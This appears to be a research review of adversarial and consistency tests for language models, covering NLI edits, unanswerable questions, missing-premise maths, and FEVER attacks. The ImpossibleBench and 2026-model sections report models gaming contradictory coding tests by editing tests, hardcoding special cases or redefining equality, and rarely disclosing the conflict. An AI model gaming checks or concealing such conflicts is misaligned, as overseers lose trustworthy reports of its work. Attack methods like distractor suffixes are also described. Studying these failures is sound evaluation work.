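A model that labelled every pair "entailment" would obey all five of Minervini and Riedel's rules but get about two-thirds of SNLI wrong. Real models also make mistakes that are logically consistent. In *NLI under the Microscope*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) split the hypotheses of 1,000 SNLI pairs into small claims. "Two men cut grass by hand", for example, becomes claims such as "There are two people" and "The people are men". They compared a model's label for the whole hypothesis with its labels for the parts. If a premise entails the whole, for instance, it must entail every part.

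GPT-4o labelled 88.5% of the whole hypotheses correctly, leaving about 115 errors. In 74.8% of those errors, or about 86, its labels for the parts were consistent with its wrong label for the whole, so the consistency check would have missed them. The check would also have flagged about 92 pairs whose overall label was right, usually because GPT-4o had mislabelled a part.

Some of those flags may be false alarms, because one of the rules is not strictly valid. Srikanth and Rudinger require that if a premise contradicts the whole hypothesis, it must contradict at least one part of it. But if Anna and Ben are the twins, "Only one of the twins is laughing" contradicts "Anna and Ben are laughing" without contradicting either "Anna is laughing" or "Ben is laughing".

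A consistency check can still put a lower limit on the number of errors. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) scores a model by the smallest number of answers that would have to change to make the whole set consistent. If a model puts Ann's birth before Bob's, Bob's before Cal's, and Cal's before Ann's, changing one answer is enough. The correct answers are consistent with each other, so correcting every error takes at least that many changes. But the number of errors can be much higher, because a model that reversed every birth order would be perfectly consistent while getting every answer wrong.

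That lower limit is most useful when the right answers don't exist yet, as in forecasting. If a model gives a 70% chance that an event will happen and a 45% chance that it won't, the forecasts add up to 115%, so we can tell that something is wrong before the outcome is known. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) cites earlier work in which more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

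Training can make a model follow one rule more closely and another less closely. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compares Qwen3-8B before and after training on forecasting, using questions with outcomes as late as 2028. It scores violations with a measure based on the profit a bettor could lock in from the inconsistency. After training, violations of the rule linking the probability of "A and B" to the probabilities of A and B fell by 75%, but violations of the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100% rose by 46%.

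## What happens when an input is built to break the task's conditions?

When a model's answers break a logical rule, you can't tell from the rule alone which answer is wrong. Test builders can avoid this problem by taking an example with a known answer and breaking one condition the answer depends on, so that the edit determines the correct response. For example, swapping who did what in a sentence can make a true statement false, which changes the correct label. Deleting a price from a maths problem can make it unsolvable, in which case the model should point out that the price is missing.

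### Swapping who did what

Kim, Malon and Kadav (2018), in *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction*, built NLI examples in which word order decides the label. In one example, the second sentence of an entailed pair is "A woman is using a large umbrella". A program finds the main verb, its subject and its object, then rewrites the sentence in the passive as "A large umbrella is being used by a woman", which keeps the entailment label. The program then swaps the woman and the umbrella to get "A woman is being used by a large umbrella", which it labels a contradiction.

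Many of the swapped sentences are absurd, so a model can predict the label without the first sentence. Kim and colleagues trained a model that was given only the second sentence, and it classified 96.0% of the passive swaps correctly. To get more plausible examples, they swapped people's names in claims from the fact-checking dataset FEVER. For example, swapping the names in the true claim "Lois Lane's name was taken from Lola Lane's name" makes it false. A model given only the claim classified 15.9% of these examples correctly.

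Another set adds invented birth and death dates after a person's name, followed by a statement about one of the dates. For example, an input might give a birth date in April and a death date in November, then state that the person died in April.

The table shows the accuracy of three models before they trained on any of these examples. DAM and ESIM are two of the models Minervini and Riedel tested.

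| Test | DAM | ESIM | Fine-tuned transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SNLI pairs | 84.6% | 87.9% | 89.8% |
| Passive, same meaning | 83.0% | 80.8% | 84.3% |
| Passive, roles swapped | 1.1% | 1.4% | 5.4% |
| Names swapped (69 examples) | 4.3% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Birth and death dates | 29.1% | 31.3% | 29.5% |

Guessing would get about 33% on the dates, because the three labels are equally common. DAM could not tell the swapped claims from the originals, because its design ignores word order. It gives the same output for both versions of the Lois Lane claim, so it can label at most one correctly. The other two models receive word order as input, but they evidently had not learned to use it here.

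Some of the labels are doubtful. Kim and colleagues removed verbs such as "meet" and "kiss", for which the swapped sentence would still be true. That filter ensures that the swapped sentence doesn't follow from the first one, but not that the two contradict each other. "Anna is watching Ben" doesn't rule out "Ben is watching Anna", so the right label for that pair is neutral. They report only accuracy for the swapped sentences, so we can't tell how many of the errors were defensible "neutral" answers. DAM can't have made many errors of that kind, because it gives the swapped sentence the same label as the original, usually entailment.

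### Edits that come with a label

Kang, Khot and colleagues (2018) wrote a more general set of rules in *AdvEntuRe* to generate training data for NLI. Each rule pairs a sentence edit with the label that should hold between the original sentence and the edited one.

| Source of the rule | Edit | Label |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | replace a word with a synonym or a more general word ("car" → "vehicle") | entailment |
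| WordNet | replace a word with its opposite | contradiction |
| PPDB, a database of paraphrases | replace a word with a paraphrase ("bike" → "motorcycle") | entailment |
| SICK | repeat a replacement found in a labelled SICK pair | the label of that pair |
| Written by hand | add "not", with "do" or "did" if needed | contradiction |

A sentence and its one-word edit make an easy pair, so Kang and colleagues also combine the edit with an existing pair. "A man is playing soccer" entails "A man is playing a game", and changing "man" to "person" in the second sentence gives "A person is playing a game". Each sentence entails the next, so "A man is playing soccer" also entails "A person is playing a game".

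Some combinations don't determine a label. For example, "The man is asleep" contradicts "The man is sprinting", and "The man is sprinting" entails both "The man is running" and "The man is alive". A sleeping man can't be running but must be alive, so the label could be either contradiction or entailment. The method leaves such cases undefined.

The rules ignore context, which produces some invalid examples. WordNet lists "air" and "atmosphere" as synonyms, so under the rules a dirt-bike rider who "catches some air" also "catches some atmosphere". The rule about cars and vehicles fails after a negation, because someone who did not buy a car may still have bought a different vehicle. NatLogAttack later dealt with the negation problem by marking contexts where the rule reverses.

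Before any retraining, DAM gave a probability of 92.1% that "The red box is in the blue box" entails "The blue box is in the red box". DAM doesn't use word order, so the two sentences are identical inputs, and it almost always predicts that a sentence entails itself. DAM was also less accurate on negation, with 76.6% accuracy on the 201 SNLI test pairs that contain a word such as "not" or "never", compared with 84.5% on the whole test set.

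### Questions the passage doesn't answer

In the examples so far, one of the ordinary labels is always correct. Rajpurkar and colleagues broke this condition in 2018 by adding unanswerable questions to SQuAD to make SQuAD 2.0. They argued that systems trained on the original SQuAD only had to find the phrase most related to the question, because the passage always contained an answer.

Crowdworkers read a Wikipedia article and, for each paragraph, wrote up to five new questions that readers could not answer from it. Each question had to mention something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. The workers also saw questions from the original SQuAD, to encourage them to write in the same style. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed whaling treaty from 1937 and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name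 of the 1937 treaty, with the Bald Eagle Protection Act as the plausible wrong answer.

In a sample of 100 of these questions, 93 were actually unanswerable. The most common kinds asked about something the paragraph doesn't cover (24), swapped a name, number or date (21), or used an antonym (20).

The systems could now abstain when their estimated probability that a question had no answer passed a threshold. The best one had scored 85.8 F1 on the original SQuAD, but after training on SQuAD 2.0 it scored 66.3 on the new test set, where people scored 89.5. A system that always abstained would have scored 48.9, because about half of the test questions have no answer. When systems or people wrongly answered an unanswerable question, they chose the planted wrong answer about half the time.

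Rajpurkar and colleagues also made unanswerable questions automatically in two ways. One paired a question with a different paragraph from the same article. The other altered the question as AddSent does in its first step, changing names and numbers and replacing words with their opposites. The best system scored 83.0 F1 when answerable questions were mixed with the mismatched ones and 89.6 when they were mixed with the altered ones, compared with 67.6 on the SQuAD 2.0 development set, where people wrote the unanswerable questions. The human-written questions were much harder, probably because the writers used more varied methods and always made sure there was a tempting answer.

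### Taking a number out of a maths problem

A maths problem allows a stricter check than a passage, because algebra can show whether the question can be answered. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) uses a problem that asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call, where the price drops to \$0.20 a minute after 16 minutes. Only one of the problem's two versions gives the starting price.

Call the missing price $x$. The first 16 minutes cost $16x$ dollars and the other 20 cost \$4, so the total is

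$$C = 16x + 20 \times 0.2 = 16x + 4.$$

The call costs \$8 if $x$ is \$0.25 and \$12 if $x$ is \$0.50. Both values of $x$ fit everything the problem still states, so it has no unique answer. The remaining text does set a lower limit on the cost, because the price "drops" to \$0.20. The starting price must have been higher than that, so the call must cost more than \$7.20.

Deleting a number doesn't always make a problem unsolvable. If the question were about the last 20 minutes, the answer would still be \$4. The problem would also have an answer if the lower price applied to the whole call, since 36 minutes at \$0.20 cost \$7.20. Nobody would read a phone tariff that way, but some bulk discounts work like that, so the same deletion in a problem about buying tiles might leave it solvable.

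Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define such problems formally. Let $P$ be the set of premises, $Q$ the question, and $\mathcal{F}(P,Q)$ the set of answers that follow logically from the premises. Removing the premise $P_i$ creates a missing-premise problem if

$$|\mathcal{F}(P,Q)| = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad |\mathcal{F}(P \setminus \{P_i\},Q)| \neq 1.$$

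Removing a premise never lets us prove more, so the second count must be zero. In the payphone problem, \$8 and \$12 are both possible, but neither follows from the information given.

Fan and colleagues built their main test set by taking GSM8K problems with two or three numerical conditions and removing one condition at random. People then discarded the problems that were still solvable, which left 582. GPT-4o judged the responses, counting one as an abstention if it identified the missing premise and either declined to answer or asked for the information. None of the models in the table abstained on more than 1.4% of the complete problems.

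| Model | Reasoning model | Abstained when a premise was missing | Average tokens, complete problem → premise missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 46.9% | 212 → 202 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | no | 44.0% | 246 → 219 |
| o1 | yes | 55.7% | 348 → 838 |
| o3-mini | yes | 23.7% | 384 → 1,516 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 16.5% | 1,226 → 3,246 |
| S1.1-32B | yes | 16.0% | 1,896 → 5,024 |

Apart from o1, the reasoning models in the table abstained much less often than the others, although they produced far longer responses. Their output often mentioned the missing premise early but kept returning to the question and suggesting what the user might have meant. They did better when the gap was obvious. Fan and colleagues created 300 mismatches, such as a story about cookies followed by a question about pencils, and DeepSeek-R1 abstained on 84.3% of them.

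### Whether training for reasoning causes the problem

The most useful comparison in that table is between the two 32B models, because S1.1-32B is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with extra training in reasoning. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared the same two models on a much broader set of questions in *AbstentionBench*. They also compared a Llama model with a version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

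AbstentionBench contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some have a false premise, some have no known answer, and some leave out necessary details. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues made three of the datasets by deleting everything before the final question in existing maths and science problems. This should be easier to spot than a single missing number. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains.

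On average, recall was 24% lower in the reasoning models than in the models they came from. It fell even in maths and science, where reasoning training improves accuracy most. Giving S1.1 more tokens to reason with improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its recall stayed flat on one set of incomplete maths problems and fell on another. Among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, size had almost no effect on recall.

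The judge was a small Llama model whose labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample of responses. Random judging errors would make the gap between two models look smaller, so they can't explain the result. A judge that often mislabeled one model's responses because of their style could create a gap, but Fan and colleagues used a different judge and found the same pattern.

A likely cause is that training usually rewards only correct final answers. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this reward by training Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on complete problems, rewarding only correct answers. The model's GSM8K accuracy rose from 83.7% to 93.9%, but its score for handling missing premises fell from 22.8 to 8.7. Every training problem had an answer, so the model was never rewarded for saying that a problem had none.

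As of September 2026, reasoning models from six families still tended to do worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, and they reasoned at least as long about the unanswerable ones, according to *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026). The performance gap was smaller in versions of the models without the reasoning training.

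Noticing that a condition is missing and reporting it are separate skills. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) presents evidence that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to tell the user. Newer tests therefore score the two skills separately. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) uses one measure for detecting the missing condition and another for abstaining. *AbstentionOPSD* measures how often a model recognises in its reasoning that a condition is missing but still gives an unsupported answer.

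### Tests that contradict the specification

Programming tasks usually come with a specification, which describes what the code should do, and tests, which check its output. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes such tasks impossible by changing the tests so that they conflict with the specification. Suppose the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, and one test requires it to return "false" for 7. A correct function fails that test, so any solution that passes must violate the specification.

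Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests in two ways. A one-off change replaces the expected output of a single test, so that a function meant to return 4 has to return 5. A conflicting change keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected output, so the same call has to return both 4 and 5. They applied both changes to 103 programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench and 349 real software repairs from SWE-bench.

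For the repair tasks, the researchers ran each altered test on the known correct fix and on the unrepaired code, both of which should fail. They removed the 8.8% of one-off changes and 3.4% of conflicting changes where at least one version passed. They couldn't check the puzzles this way because the puzzles had no standard solutions.

This check shows that the known fix can't pass, but a different honest solution might if the specification allows one. The conflicting tests are safer because no ordinary function can return two different values for the same call.

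A model's cheating rate is the share of impossible tasks it passes. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others added a special case, such as "if x is 7, return false". A few solutions redefined "equal" so that every comparison succeeded, or counted the test's calls to the function and changed the output on the second call.

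These rates come from the strictest of four sets of instructions, under which the model had to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5's cheating rate was 1% with those instructions and 92% with looser ones. The loosest version required the model to both follow the specification and pass all the tests. That is impossible on these puzzles, so a model that passes the tests has met one of the two requirements.

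Strict wording had less effect on the repairs, where it lowered GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tests from 66% to 54%. Letting the models submit a flag asking for human help worked much better, lowering GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The flag had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

### Results for 2026 models

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) ran a smaller test of this kind on newer models. They wrote 20 short Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. One task was to recognise palindromes while ignoring case and punctuation, but a test required the function to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The instructions told the model to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, but also said that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed.

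Each of the five main models worked on every task under six conditions, for 120 attempts per model.

| Model | Attempts that cheated |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% |

The conditions varied the pressure on the model, up to a threat of shutdown, and whether it was told that a human would review every change. Neither factor had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple tests.

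Ozer and Nti then added one sentence stating that the specification takes priority if a test contradicts it. They ran 280 more attempts, 40 for each of seven models, and found no cheating. The earlier cheating therefore depended on the instructions. Without the added sentence, the models had two conflicting goals, and most followed the one that determined whether their work would be accepted. With only 40 attempts per model, a cheating rate of a few per cent could easily have gone unnoticed.

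Instructions don't always work this well. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of a different set of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. For its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, the rate fell from 45.0% to 37.5% with the instruction. These rates aren't comparable with Ozer and Nti's because the tasks differ.

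### When an assumption is more helpful

The main objection to these tests is that people routinely leave out details, which a good assistant often fills in sensibly. Someone who asks how long a 300-kilometre drive takes probably wants "about three hours", not a request for the car's speed. A test that counts every assumption as an error will favour models that are tiresome to use.

Tong and colleagues deal with this by scoring five kinds of response instead of two. Their scores would apply to the payphone problem like this:

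| Response | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the price for the first 16 minutes?" | asks for the missing premise | 1.0 |
| "\$4 plus 16 times the starting price." | gives a conditional answer | 0.6 |
| "There isn't enough information to say." | abstains | 0.3 |
| "Assuming \$0.50 a minute at first, \$12." | states an assumption | −0.3 |
| "\$12." | invents a value silently | −1.0 |

Answering "\$12" without comment should rank last, because the user can't tell that the model made up a price. The rest of the order is debatable. A stated assumption shows the user what is missing and is easy to correct, so it may be more useful than a bare refusal, even though the refusal scores higher. Asking the user is best in a conversation, but a program that runs overnight has nobody to reply, so the conditional answer would be better there.

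The tests also score stated assumptions differently. Fan and colleagues require the model to decline or ask, so "Assuming \$0.50 a minute" counts as a failure. AbstentionBench's definition of abstaining includes expressing uncertainty or adding caveats, so its judge might count the same reply as abstaining. The same model can therefore have quite different abstention rates on the two tests, even if neither is wrong.

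A fairer test would exclude problems whose missing information any reader would fill in the same way, such as the number of days in a week. It would also include the intact version of each problem, as *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) does with language puzzles that differ by one deleted example. Without the intact versions, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

The instructions should state which requirement takes priority and that the model may decline. Including this guidance changes what the test measures, though. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall, but a user who accidentally leaves out a number won't have written such a prompt. Running the test with and without the guidance would separate what a model can do from what it does by default.

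The objection also matters less if what the model tells the user is scored separately from its final answer, because a model can report the conflict whichever requirement it puts first. In Ozer and Nti's original experiment, passing the contradictory test was arguably reasonable, since the instructions made acceptance depend on it. But the three models that cheated recognised the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time and clearly disclosed it in only 27% of cases.

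## Which strategy yields the most valid failures for the effort?

Success rates from different studies can't show which attack works best, because the studies use different tasks, target models and validity checks. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 attacks on fact-checking systems and found no common framework for evaluating them.

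The closest thing to a fair comparison is *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* (2019), in which Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues tested the same six systems against three kinds of attack on claims from FEVER, a fact-checking test. They also checked a sample of the altered claims by hand.

### Three ways to rewrite a claim

All three attacks change only the claim and keep the original evidence, because a completely new claim would need new evidence from Wikipedia.

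For the hand-written attack, Thorne and colleagues looked for common sentence patterns in FEVER's training claims and wrote 61 rules for rewriting the claims. One FEVER claim is "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni", which is false because Peter Yates directed the film and D'Antoni produced it.

| Kind of rule | Number of rules | New claim | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the meaning | 19 | "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt" | Refuted |
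| Simple negation | 19 | "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" | Supported |
| Complex negation | 23 | "There is a movie called Bullitt which wasn't directed by Phillip D'Antoni" | Supported |

A negation reliably flips the label only if the new claim exactly denies the old one. For example, one rule turns "X was born in Y" into "X was never born". This flips the label if the original claim is true, but if the original names the wrong city, both claims are false.

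The semantically equivalent rules are Ribeiro and colleagues' search-and-replace rules, derived from paraphrases that changed a model's answer. Thorne and colleagues tried three sets, one from attacks on a film-review classifier and two from attacks on NSMN, the best system in the original FEVER competition. Building rules from 1,000 claims took about a day, while building them from all 9,999 took over two months.

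The third attack replaces nouns and adjectives with WordNet synonyms, then back-translates the claim. A translation model scores the results. Thorne and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter, and also the highest-scoring quarter because some of its claims were nonsense full of repeated words.

### Potency and resilience

They took 1,000 claims from each attack, balanced across the three labels, and checked about 100 per attack for grammar and correct labelling. Write $c_a$ for the share of attack $a$'s claims that are correct, $S$ for the set of systems, and $f_{s,a}$ for the FEVER score of system $s$ on those claims, from 0 to 1. The potency of an attack is its average error rate multiplied by its share of correct claims:

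$$\mathrm{Potency}(a) = c_a \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\big(1 - f_{s,a}\big).$$

| Attack | Raw error | Correct claims | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.16% | 89.5% | 56.53% |
| None (unmodified claims) | 44.79% | 97.0% | 43.46% |
| Equivalent rules, from 9,999 FEVER claims | 57.84% | 62.5% | 36.15% |
| Equivalent rules, from 1,000 FEVER claims | 53.90% | 55.0% | 29.65% |
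| Equivalent rules, from film reviews | 47.36% | 50.0% | 23.68% |
| WordNet synonyms and back-translation | 65.64% | 34.0% | 22.32% |

The synonym attack caused the most errors but had the lowest potency, because two-thirds of its claims were faulty. It often picked a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, and sometimes replaced a name with a pronoun, which FEVER's guidelines don't allow. Every automatic attack had lower potency than the unmodified claims.

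The equivalent rules often failed by changing "a" to "the" or deleting "only". A person could spot such a rule in seconds, and Ribeiro and colleagues' method has people screen the rules. Thorne and colleagues don't mention screening the FEVER rules, so the method might do better with a few minutes of human help. The hand-written rules mostly failed on unforeseen sentences. For example, one rule changed "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini" to "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer".

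A second measure, resilience, scores the systems. It averages a system's scores over the set of attacks $A$, giving more weight to attacks with more correct claims:

$$\mathrm{Resilience}(s) = \frac{\sum_{a\in A} c_a f_{s,a}}{\sum_{a\in A} c_a}.$$

The most resilient system, at 58.66%, was a transformer that had come fourth in the original competition. NSMN scored 51.09%. However, the transformer labelled most of the rule-written claims NotEnoughInfo, a label that needs no evidence. A system that gave every claim that label would score about 33% on those claims, higher than three of the six systems.

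### What potency leaves open

Potency is meant to reward valid failures, but the raw error includes faulty claims. If a claim has the wrong label, a system that classifies it correctly is marked wrong. Multiplying by the share of correct claims shrinks the total but leaves those false errors in it.

We can still work out limits. Let $e$ be the raw error, $c$ the share of correct claims, $v$ the error rate on correct claims and $u$ the error rate on faulty ones. Then

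$$e = cv + (1-c)u.$$

Nobody measured $u$, but it must lie between 0 and 1, so

$$\frac{e-(1-c)}{c} \;\le\; v \;\le\; \frac{e}{c}.$$

For the hand-written rules, the lower limit is (0.6316 − 0.105)/0.895, or 59%, and the upper limit is 0.6316/0.895, or 71%. For the synonym attack, the lower limit is just below zero and the upper limit is 1.93, so the true error rate on its valid claims could be anything from 0% to 100%. Thorne and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it follows from their figures. The last column below gives $cv$, the share of all claims that are valid and fooled the systems.

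| Attack | Error rate on valid claims | Valid failures among all claims |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 59–71% | 53–63% |
| None (unmodified claims) | 43–46% | 42–45% |
| Equivalent rules, from 9,999 FEVER claims | 33–93% | 20–58% |
| Equivalent rules, from 1,000 FEVER claims | 16–98% | 9–54% |
| Equivalent rules, from film reviews | 0–95% | 0–47% |
| WordNet synonyms and back-translation | 0–100% | 0–34% |

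The hand-written rules beat the unmodified claims regardless of what happened on the faulty claims, but the best set of equivalent rules may not have. With about 100 claims checked per attack, the hand-written rules' 89.5% could easily be off by six points. Even at 83.5%, at least 47% of the rule-written claims would be valid failures, slightly more than the 45% maximum for unmodified claims. The synonym attack's deficit is less certain, because its 34% could be off by nine points.

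*Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (2019), a plan for a competition, gives an earlier definition that avoids the problem. It takes the error rate on only the claims that the organisers accept and multiplies it by the acceptance rate. The result is the share of submitted claims that are valid failures.

Potency also counts errors that the systems would have made anyway. The hand-written rules raised the average error from 44.4% on the claims they started from to 63.2%. Faulty claims can account for at most 10.5 points of that increase of about 19.

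Most of the accuracy loss seems to come from misinterpreting the new claims, not from failing to find evidence. When Thorne and colleagues gave two baseline models the right evidence, accuracy still fell from 82–84% to 61–63%. Five of the six systems also lost more accuracy on negated claims than on claims that kept their original meaning, which suggests they relied on word overlap.

### What more human work buys

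*The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes the competition, held later in 2019, in which teams each submitted up to 1,000 claims intended to fool eight systems. The baseline was a version of the hand-written rules. The organisers judged 82.33% of its claims correct, and its potency was 49.68%.

Every competing team scored higher. The best team that met the rules, TMLab, reached a potency of 66.83% with 84.81% of its claims correct. It had a language model write claims that combined facts from two linked Wikipedia pages, then had people label them and add the evidence. This takes much more work per claim than running a rule. Another team wrote most of its claims by hand, but the organisers judged only 64.71% of them correct, so human writing doesn't guarantee valid claims.

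A well-chosen template can reduce accuracy just as much. The team with the low correctness rate used one to write claims comparing the sizes of geographic regions, which required combining several facts. No system gave both the right label and the right evidence for any of the 38 claims that the organisers accepted, and systems gave the right label only 16% of the time.

Rules written for one task don't work well on others. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied the meaning-preserving FEVER rules to five other language tests, counted successes among inputs the target models had originally classified correctly, and then filtered the results.

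| Attack | Success before filtering, range over five tests | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER rules that keep the meaning | 0.3–6.6% | 0–2.5% |
| SCPN (new sentence structure) | 44–88% | 1.5–8.3% |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 49–95% | 1.6–9.0% |

The paraphrasing methods do better here, probably because few sentences outside FEVER fit the patterns. The comparison also leaves out the negations, which had hurt most of the FEVER systems more.

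The abstract of *Adversarial GLUE* describes around 90% of the examples as invalid or ambiguous, but automatic filters removed many of them for other reasons. An example had to fool three models, and word-swapping attacks could change no more than 15% of the words. These filters alone removed 60–80% of the examples, so the last column is a lower limit on valid failures.

### Six attacks on one reading test

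The FEVER experiment doesn't include distractor sentences, but AdvRACE does. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2021) built AdvRACE from RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions from school exams. They tried six attacks and had annotators answer 50 questions from most of the resulting sets. Annotators could also mark a question as unanswerable. Accuracy in the table is the average for BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT.

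| Change to the question or passage | Average accuracy | Questions people found valid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 50 of 50 |
| Add two distractor sentences | 52.8% | 49 of 50 |
| Swap letters inside important words | 63.7% | 50 of 50 |
| Replace the wrong options with phrases from the passage | 44.4% | 49 of 50 |
| Replace the wrong options with generated ones | 65.2% | 49 of 50 |
| Paraphrase the passage with SCPN | 68.4% | 35 of 50 |
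| Replace words with near-synonyms | 72.5% | not tested |

The distractor sentences lowered the models' scores by almost 27 points and were nearly always valid, even though crowdworkers didn't filter them, as they had AddSent's sentences in 2017. A program makes each one by altering the question much as AddSent does and joining it to one of the question's existing wrong options. It needs no access to the target model. People answered 5 of the 49 valid questions wrongly and none of the 50 originals, but Si and colleagues read the five cases and attributed them to ordinary mistakes.

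Paraphrasing looks much worse. It lowered scores by about 11 points, but 15 of the 50 questions had become unanswerable, usually because the new passage had lost key information. If 30% of the whole set is unanswerable, a 37-point drop on those questions would explain the entire loss. The attack may therefore have produced hardly any valid failures beyond the models' usual ones. Si and colleagues left it out of the final benchmark. They also left out word replacement because it didn't transfer; replacements chosen to fool RoBERTa lowered that model's score by 13 points but the other three models' scores by only 4 to 6.

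Taking wrong options from the passage caused the most errors, but some of those options are nearly right. In one passage, a boy comes home crying with "zeroes" on his Chinese spelling test. According to the answer key, he cried because "he failed in the Chinese exam", but the model chose the new option "'zeroes' on his Chinese spelling test". A random sample of 50 questions can easily miss doubtful cases like this.

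### Whether language models have made paraphrases safer

The paraphrasing tools in these comparisons are old. Current language models write far better English but still often change the meaning. In CatAttack, about 40% of candidates failed the check for consistent meaning, and a similar problem occurs in fact-checking.

In *AtomEval*, Cen (2026) instructed language models to reword false FEVER claims so that they stayed false but fooled a checker based on Llama 3 8B. Annotators judged 217 of 420 rewrites invalid. In one case, the claim said that the film *Reign Over Me* was made in 2010, but the rewrite gave the correct year, 2007, so a checker would be right to accept it.

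The main experiment started from 400 false claims that the checker had classified correctly. Depending on the strategy, GPT-4's rewrites fooled the checker 3–8% of the time, while rewrites by Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, fooled it 16–56% of the time. An automatic validity filter reduced these rates to 2–7% for GPT-4 and 12–34% for Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B therefore seems to have produced more valid failures, although the filter misses some contradictions and Cen tested only one checker.

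### Why distractors don't fit single-sentence claims

A distractor sentence works on a passage because the question stays the same. A claim has no separate question, so adding "The library opened in 1961" to the claim "The museum opened in 1952" gives the system two statements to verify. The combined claim is false if either statement is false, and unverifiable if Wikipedia doesn't mention the library. The added sentence isn't a distractor because it can change the correct answer.

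A phrase that is always true avoids this. In *FACTEVAL*, Mamta and Cocarascu (2025) added "and true is true" three times to the end of each FEVER claim. With a few worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 41.2% and Mistral 7B's from 83.8% to 77.5%. Changing phrases like "did not" to "didn't" lowered accuracy only to 63.3% and 81.9%, so most of the loss comes from the added phrase.

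An attacker can also add text to the evidence, which Thorne and colleagues treated as fixed. Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022), in *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, altered the source documents automatically and found large drops in performance. But planted disinformation isn't a distractor either, because a careful reader who trusts the documents could reach the same wrong verdict. Adding a document about a different museum would be a fairer test.

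### The strategies side by side

| | Distractor sentence | Paraphrase | Broken rule or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the correct answer | The original text stays, and the new sentence is about something else | A judgement that the meaning is the same | The edit itself, or a logical rule that the answers must obey |
| Usual cause of invalid examples | The new sentence also answers the question | A wrong synonym, a lost detail or a changed quantity | A sentence the rule's author didn't foresee, or missing information that readers can infer |
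| Human labour | Low with good templates, otherwise a check of each sentence | High, because each failure needs reading | Writing the rules once and checking samples; much more for hand-written questions |
| Model access | None for templates, weights or probabilities for the strongest searches | None for plain rewording, answers or probabilities for a search | Usually none, but probabilities help in a search for inconsistent answers |
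| Transfer | Good for readable sentences, poor for gibberish | Uneven, and often poor for word swaps | Good between models on the same task, poor between tasks |
| Suitable tasks | Long passages, retrieved documents, word problems | Almost any, especially short questions | Claims, inference, maths and code |
| Weakness exposed | Overstability: matching words without checking what they refer to | Oversensitivity to wording | Overstability, inconsistent answers, or failure to notice that a task is impossible |

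The best choice also depends on what the target model can already do. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven kinds of change to the same 100 GSM8K problems, and only GPT-4o-mini collapsed when context was added. More models have struggled with missing information. *GSM-Plus* (2024) contains altered GSM8K problems, some of which lack a necessary statement, and most of the models tested failed to point out the gap. In *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.1 70B scored over 85% on most GSM-Plus variations but notably lower on problems with missing statements. For a model that already ignores irrelevant sentences, deleting a condition is probably a better use of a tester's time.

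### Choosing a strategy

None of these comparisons includes the hours of human work behind each attack, so nobody can calculate exactly how much work each valid failure takes, but the results still support some rough advice.

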